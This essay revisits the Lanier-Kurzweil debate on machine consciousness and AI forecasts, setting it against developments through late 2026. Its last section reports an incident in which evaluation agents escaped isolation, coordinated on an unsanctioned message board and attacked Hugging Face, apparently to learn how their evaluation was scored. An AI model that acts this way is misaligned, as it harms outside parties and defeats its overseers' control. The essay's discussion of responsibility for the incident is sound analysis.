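Du Pasquier also reports that Dennett dismissed the hope of soon achieving physical immortality through cell repair, calling it a foolish technocratic fantasy that underestimated how complex life is. Du Pasquier was paraphrasing more than a year after the event, so this is weak evidence of Dennett's exact view. Lanier asked whether Dennett accepted the sixth belief, that computers will soon overwhelm people. If the paraphrase is accurate, Dennett rejected one of the promises that went with that belief, for a reason close to Lanier's own. He could still have expected computers to overtake people,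 since that does not depend on cell repair.

### Can experience be an illusion?

Lanier and Dennett had been arguing about consciousness for years. As Lanier tells it, Dennett would say that humans were specialized computers and that it was sentimental to insist on a fundamental difference. Lanier would ask Dennett whether he didn't experience his own life. Dennett would typically answer that experience is an illusion that arises because one part of a machine needs a model of what the rest is doing.

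Lanier replied that an illusion is itself an experience. A traveller in the desert may be wrong that there is water ahead, but not that there seems to be. He once suggested that certain professional philosophers were the only people anyone could definitively prove to lack inner experience. But he really thought that they had it and wouldn't admit it, most often because they enjoyed annoying people.

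This is a good reply to anyone who denies that people have experiences, but Dennett's position was subtler. In Genetic Literacy Project's *‘We are machines—but astoundingly complex ones’* (2024), he says that people cannot observe the complicated machinery in their brains. They get only a digested version, a "user-illusion", which they mistake for "the most indubitable and intimately known reality of all". Similarly, a computer screen shows a picture of a folder that lets a user find files without knowing anything about the disk, though there is no little folder inside the machine. On this account, people do have experiences but are badly mistaken about what experiences are.

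Lanier can still ask why the illusion should feel like anything to the person who has it. Dennett's answer was that once science has explained everything people believe, say and do about their experience, it has nothing left to explain. Lanier cannot settle this by appealing to his own experience, because they disagree about what that experience consists of. Even if he is right, he has established only that he himself is conscious, which doesn't show whether a computer could be.

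### Who belongs inside the circle

Lanier therefore turned to the moral question of who belongs inside a person's circle of empathy, and so deserves respect and rights. Roughly speaking, liberals want to widen the circle and conservatives want to narrow it. He thought that attempts to prove that a computer could be sentient were the modern version of proofs of God's existence. He expected a new Kant to eventually show, at tedious length, that they were futile, but he didn't have the patience to do it himself. Everyone has to draw the circle somewhere, so faith must play some part in the choice, including his own choice to leave computers out.

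If the matter comes down to faith, Lanier cannot say that a colleague who includes computers in the circle of empathy has made a mistake. He can only point to bad effects, such as poor software and people who stop taking responsibility for their machines. These harms are real, but they all come from including something that feels nothing. Lanier doesn't weigh the opposite error of excluding something that can suffer. This is surprising, because his postscript treats the widening of the circle as the kind of long-term progress he most wants to believe in.

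According to Kurzweil, Brooks wrote that Lanier "turns out to be a closet Searlean". The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written rules for matching symbols. He argued that the answers could satisfy Chinese speakers without the person understanding a word, and concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to produce a mind.

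Kurzweil agreed with Brooks and added that Lanier, like Searle, assumes his conclusion. That charge is unfair to Searle, who had an argument, even if many critics reply that the person does not understand Chinese but the whole system of person and rules does. The charge is more accurate about Lanier, but he had already said that his decision rested on faith.

The comparison with Searle fits another passage of the essay better. Lanier doubts that anyone could detect a computer without a culture to interpret it, and says that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater. Searle also argued that a physical process counts as computation only because an observer treats it that way. If that is right, consciousness can't consist of computation, because a toothache hurts whether or not anyone interprets it.

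Dennett (2001), in *The Computational Perspective*, used an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that helps to answer this. Hofstadter had imagined someone coming across a running computer and asking why it doesn't stop. It doesn't stop because it is working out the digits of pi, which never end because pi is irrational. Martians who took the machine for a heater could measure its warmth, but they could not explain what it was doing until they recognized the number. Pi is the same on Mars, so in this case at least the computation is more than a local custom.

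Dennett conceded that computation is a "murky" idea. He said that almost any process can be described as a computation, and that doing so is usually, but not always, fruitful. That qualification makes him a poor fit for Lanier's first belief, that information patterns are the ultimate way to understand reality. But he came close to it when he said that computation explains the patterns in everything that reproduces or has meaning.

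Kurzweil joined Lanier in rejecting the third belief, that experience is unreal or unimportant. He called consciousness the most important question about what exists, and said that a world with nobody to experience it might as well not exist. Scientists can match brain activity with what people report feeling, but he thought no instrument could detect experience itself unless its designers built philosophical assumptions into it. In his view, this is why some people call experience an illusion, since a scientific picture of the world can leave it out and still be consistent.

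Kurzweil also liked the phrase "circle of empathy", but at first he took it to mean the boundary of what a person regards as "me". He observed that people identify only a little with their toes and still less with the contents of their intestines. Lanier meant something different, since a stranger can belong inside his circle without being part of anyone's self.

Kurzweil returned to Lanier's meaning of the circle when he asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside it. Computers could already imitate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster of neurons, in great detail, and he asked where Lanier could stand on this "slippery slope". Taken literally, the question is easy, because nobody owes respect or rights to a single neuron and so nobody owes them to a simulated one. It becomes hard as the simulation grows. If engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time with devices that did the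 same work, the person would go on talking and behaving as before, and it would be hard to say at which replacement experience disappeared.

Someone who agreed with Searle could answer that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated sum is still a sum, and nobody knows which of the two consciousness resembles more. Kurzweil's view that no instrument can detect experience also counts against him, because a perfect copy of a brain would then show only that engineers had reproduced its behaviour. People would still have to decide on other grounds whether it felt anything. Neither he nor Lanier had a way to find out, so they were disagreeing about whether to give such a copy the benefit of the doubt.

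Kurzweil described copying a brain, whereas the makers of the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 trained them largely on human writing. That writing is full of talk about feelings, so a chatbot's fluent talk about feelings is poor evidence of whether it has any. Researchers still have no accepted test for experience in a machine, and companies have had to act without one. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, started a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025. That August it let some versions of Claude end persistently abusive conversations, while saying that it was highly uncertain about the models' moral status. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, urged developers not to build systems that seem conscious, because people would come to believe that they were and demand rights for them. Suleyman's worry is much like Lanier's, while Anthropic was guarding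 against the error Lanier had left out, which is to disregard the welfare of a machine that does have experiences.

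## The disputed forecasts against the record to 2026

Lanier and Kurzweil had argued mostly about what machines would be able to do. In 2026 anyone could test a machine's abilities, though nobody could test whether it had feelings.

### Code and mathematics

In 2000, Lanier wrote that people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could write software able to design its own successors. He thought computers would never become "virtuoso engineers" if software developed over the next fifty years as it had over the previous fifty.

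The first half of that period has gone very differently. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026).

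Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof may need new ideas and a single wrong step invalidates it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

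Two other results from that month bear on Lanier's complaint, made about his slow laptop, that a program's work often grows faster than its data. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its work grows only in proportion to the network's size, and the three researchers who posted it credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model.

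The other result supports Lanier. OpenAI's AI-generated proof shows that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer (explained in Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). Each table has *n*² entries, so doubling the number of entries multiplies the work by about 2.2, and no future programmer can reduce that to 2. Lanier had called such limits "nasty mathematical facts of life".

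AI has not yet taken over the design of its successors. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. But AI does speed up the people who do this work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, mainly because of AI's help with research.

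Kurzweil was right that machines would gain broad intellectual abilities, and Lanier was wrong to judge software's future by its poor record. Lanier's more careful claim, that faster chips would not be enough without new ideas, has held up well.

### How the machines learned

Kurzweil's main plan was to copy the brain, and the believers whom Lanier criticized hoped that software would evolve. Neither approach produced the language models of 2026.

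A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. The training program feeds it a passage from a vast collection of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave the actual next word the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero if the network was certain of the correct word and grows as *p* falls. The program uses calculus to find how a small change to each weight would alter the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further, rewarding answers that people prefer and solutions that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

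Darwinian search changes things at random and keeps whatever works. Neural network training instead uses calculus to work out how to change billions of weights at once, which makes it practical to train networks far too large for random search. The reward stage is more like selection, since the model makes many attempts and training favours the successful ones, but the program still calculates how to change the weights. Evolutionary search has a smaller role. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, keeps the best of many candidate programs and varies them again, but a language model generates the variations. Lanier wrote of Darwin that "I won't count on him to write code", and he was right about the main route to AI.

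Brain mapping has moved much more slowly than Kurzweil expected. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the 139,255 neurons of a fruit fly and about 50 million connections between them. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) maps about 523 million connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Kurzweil put the human brain at 100 trillion connections, roughly 190,000 times as many as in the mouse map.

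In 2001, Kurzweil said that the speed and cost-effectiveness of brain scanning were doubling every year. Even if the largest map of brain connections doubled in size every year from 2025, it would not reach 100 trillion connections until about 2043, twelve years after he expected detailed models of every region. Such a map also leaves out much of what a working model needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. Nobody has built the brain-recording robots that he expected by about 2030.

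Kurzweil did much better with his stress on self-organizing methods, which he noted often behave in ways "not predictable by the designer". He briefly suggested that large neural networks might learn language and then read the world's literature, which is close to what happened, although he preferred a different route that proved wrong. He expected networks to do this by the 2010s, and OpenAI's GPT-3, an early model that could write fluently on almost any subject, appeared in 2020.

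Lanier also deserves some credit. He complained in the manifesto that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality*, Lanier (2003) traced the fault to the founders of computer science, who modelled information on signals travelling down a wire. The sender and receiver must agree in advance on what each signal means, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. A nervous system takes in many measurements at once and uses each to interpret the others. Lanier wanted software to become "an ever better guesser instead of a perfect decoder", making predictions and using its mistakes to improve them.

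His example was a program that tracked faces. It broke a camera image into many small features and compared their arrangement with the arrangements in known faces, so a speck of dirt on the lens did little harm. He hoped to build large systems the same way, from small modules that would recognize one another's outputs as patterns. Each module would have an interface that a person or another module could operate.

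This idea anticipated current AI. A language model makes guesses and learns from its errors, and it can usually answer a question full of spelling mistakes. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, can use software designed for people by clicking and typing. But Lanier presented the idea as an untested hope for more reliable programs, and guessing has made programs unreliable in a different way. A language model may give a wrong answer that sounds right, which is harder to notice than the crashes common in brittle programs.

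The proof of the Riemann hypothesis combined the two approaches. Claude could try ideas that might fail because Lean would reject any step that did not follow. Lanier had treated the demand for perfection as a weakness of software, but people need it to check a guesser's work.

### Is complex software still unreliable?

Lanier had called it "essentially impossible" to make complex software that was reliable, easy to modify and secure. He said programmers could only come close, and at great expense. In 2003 he added that ordinary error correction works when the code is sound and only the transmission is faulty. If the code itself may be wrong, the code that checks it may be wrong too, and so on without end.

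Proof checkers offer a solution, because everything can rest on one small checking program that people examine very carefully. The obstacle was the labour required. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). In a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found.

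These proofs cover particular properties. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the library does everything its users want. Still, the proofs undermine Lanier's claim about expense, since AI can now do a kind of work that few projects could previously afford.

Most software has no such proof. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The count shows how many flaws were there to find, but not that software became twice as bad in a year, because the count also rises when people search harder. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these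 flaws, but that is still about 1,400 out of 100,000.

Repairs have not kept pace with discoveries. VulnCheck reviewed the flaws that Anthropic's AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

A similar gap separates writing code from delivering a product. Kurzweil's estimate, a doubling every six years, would have made programmers about 18 times as productive in 2026 as in 2001. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Judged by code alone, his estimate would be too low, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan (September 2026) reports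 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, fit it to existing systems and persuade others to use it.

Lanier's description of ordinary software therefore remains largely accurate. But he was wrong to think that the difficulty could not be overcome, or that it would prevent machines from becoming capable. AI advanced while running on the same flawed systems, including Linux, which he hated.

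### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's first deadline was 2020, when he expected $1,000 to buy the 20 million billion calculations a second that he thought a brain performed. In September of that year, Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, a graphics card, at $699. It could perform about 30 trillion standard 32-bit calculations a second, or 43 trillion per $1,000, about 1/470 of the predicted speed. With the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, it reached about 340 trillion per $1,000, still only about 1/60 of the prediction. Both figures exclude the price of the rest of the computer.

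At one doubling a year, as Kurzweil assumed, hardware would have closed even the larger gap in about nine years. Prices did not fall that fast. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that the price-performance of graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, nine doublings take more than 22 years, which moves his date from 2020 to after 2040.

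He could cite Moravec's view that simpler procedures might do the brain's work with a thousandth of the computation. That would lower the target to 20 trillion calculations a second, which the card exceeded, but he based his date on a different estimate. The $1,000 machine also mattered less than he supposed, because companies ran their best models in data centers worth billions and customers used them over the internet.

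The software date of about 2030 looks much better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time without those instructions.

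ELIZA, a simple 1960s program, won 23% of the time in the same experiment. This gives some support to Lanier's claim that a machine can succeed because people are easy to fool. But gullibility can't explain the whole result, since the same judges did much worse against GPT-4.5 than against ELIZA. Lanier's own forecast about the test failed, because the annual contest stopped after 2019 without awarding its main cash prize.

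In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass a harder version of the Turing test by 2029, with Kapor betting against it. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the people. A machine that passes a five-minute test could still fail this one, because two hours give an expert far more chances to find a weakness. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil kept to 2029 but said a machine would probably pass sooner.

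He also kept to 2045 for the singularity, within the range he gave in 2001. But by 2025 he was describing it less as the dominance of nonbiological intelligence than as a merger with AI that would expand human intelligence a millionfold (MIT News, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, 2025). Others use the word for something that has already begun. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders think AI is now driving change faster than people can keep up. That could be true long before machines dominate human thought or merge with it.

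Forecasters still disagree by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) chose 2047. This milestone is closer to what Kurzweil expected around 2030 than to his singularity, so the panel's median dates are about two decades later than his.

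The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical proofs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited that progress, and he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Kurzweil's date of 2030 is now a serious forecast, though many informed people reject it. In 2000, Lanier thought it deserved less credit than that.

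### Work and wealth

Lanier's "planet of helpdesks" has not come about. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 5.2 million people in computing and mathematical occupations in May 2023, or roughly 3% of employees. Many others lose time to passwords and updates, but looking after computers is still far from everyone's job. AI may shrink this work further, since language models can now do much of the data copying and conversion that Lanier expected to exhaust biologists.

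Mass unemployment has not arrived either. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, December 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023 (Fortune, December 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That count is only a rough guide, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or replace people with AI without saying so.

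Lanier's forecast that the very richest would pull away from everyone else has proved more accurate. In its *World Inequality Report 2026*, the World Inequality Lab (2025) found that the richest 0.001% of adults held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and more than 6% in 2025. The increase doesn't prove that computers were the main cause, since tax policy and rising asset prices also matter. Lanier's prediction that the rich would buy better genes and near-immortality concerned the middle of the century, so it can't be judged yet.

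Kurzweil had replied that new technologies quickly become almost free. Free chatbots support his claim, but a service that is free to use can still make its owners extremely rich. Lanier has been largely right about who owns the wealth, and Kurzweil about who can use the technology.

Lanier now wants people to earn money from what they contribute to AI. Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative* summarizes a May 2026 interview in which he argued that a universal basic income would be unstable and proposed an economy of new creative work instead. In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, Boran (2026) reports that Lanier compares a language model to Wikipedia, except that the model's contributors are harder to see and had less choice about taking part.

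Paying contributors would require measuring how much each one contributed to an answer. Wikipedia records who made every edit, but training a model combines billions of documents into one set of weights and keeps no such record. Researchers can estimate a document's influence, but those estimates are far from sufficient for setting a fair wage. Lanier's proposal gives a good reason to develop a better measure, but does not yet provide one.

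Lanier has also become friendlier to the technology. In 2000 he said that the whole enterprise of AI rested on "an intellectual mistake". He begins his essay for USC Annenberg, *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, by saying that AI has helped people and made programmers more productive. At Brown University in April 2026, when he was a scientist at Microsoft Research, he said of the tool itself, "I'm kind of down with it". Brown's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026) reports that he objected to the culture and economics around it, and preferred to see AI as "a collaboration of humans".

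He described a language model there as doing statistics on the order of words and the distance between them, and was surprised that something so simple worked so well. This fairly describes the first stage of training, but it leaves out the rewards models get for solving problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also hard to describe in those terms. It drew on centuries of human mathematics, but some of the decisive steps were new, and Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

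Kurzweil now says something similar to Lanier about where AI comes from. "It did not come from Mars," he says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). "We created that." He sees putting language into machines as a way for people to expand who they are, and he expects that expansion to be exponential. Lanier wants to keep track of the people behind the machine, while Kurzweil expects the difference between person and machine to matter less and less.

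### Who answers for an agent?

Lanier wrote in 2000 that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." An incident in July 2026 tested that claim. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

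In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames OpenAI. He says it took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released the agents into a poorly contained environment because it badly wanted to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting experimental self-driving cars on a highway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

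This is Lanier's argument applied to a real case, and it is convincing as a judgment about blame. People chose to run the experiment and could have contained it better. An owner who lets a dangerous dog loose is responsible for the bite even if he didn't choose the victim. In November, California sued OpenAI on similar grounds, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

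But Lanier also wanted to hold individuals responsible. No one at OpenAI told 700 agents to attack Hugging Face, and the decisions that made the attack possible may have been spread across many employees. California sued the company. Lanier's principle works best here if people can be held responsible for deciding to take a risk as well as for the harm that followed, and if an organization can be held responsible along with its members.

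His prediction that people would remain in control has fared worse. The agents found a way to cooperate that their makers had not approved and used it against an outside company. A court can still hold OpenAI responsible for the damage, but that would not mean people were in control while the agents caused it.
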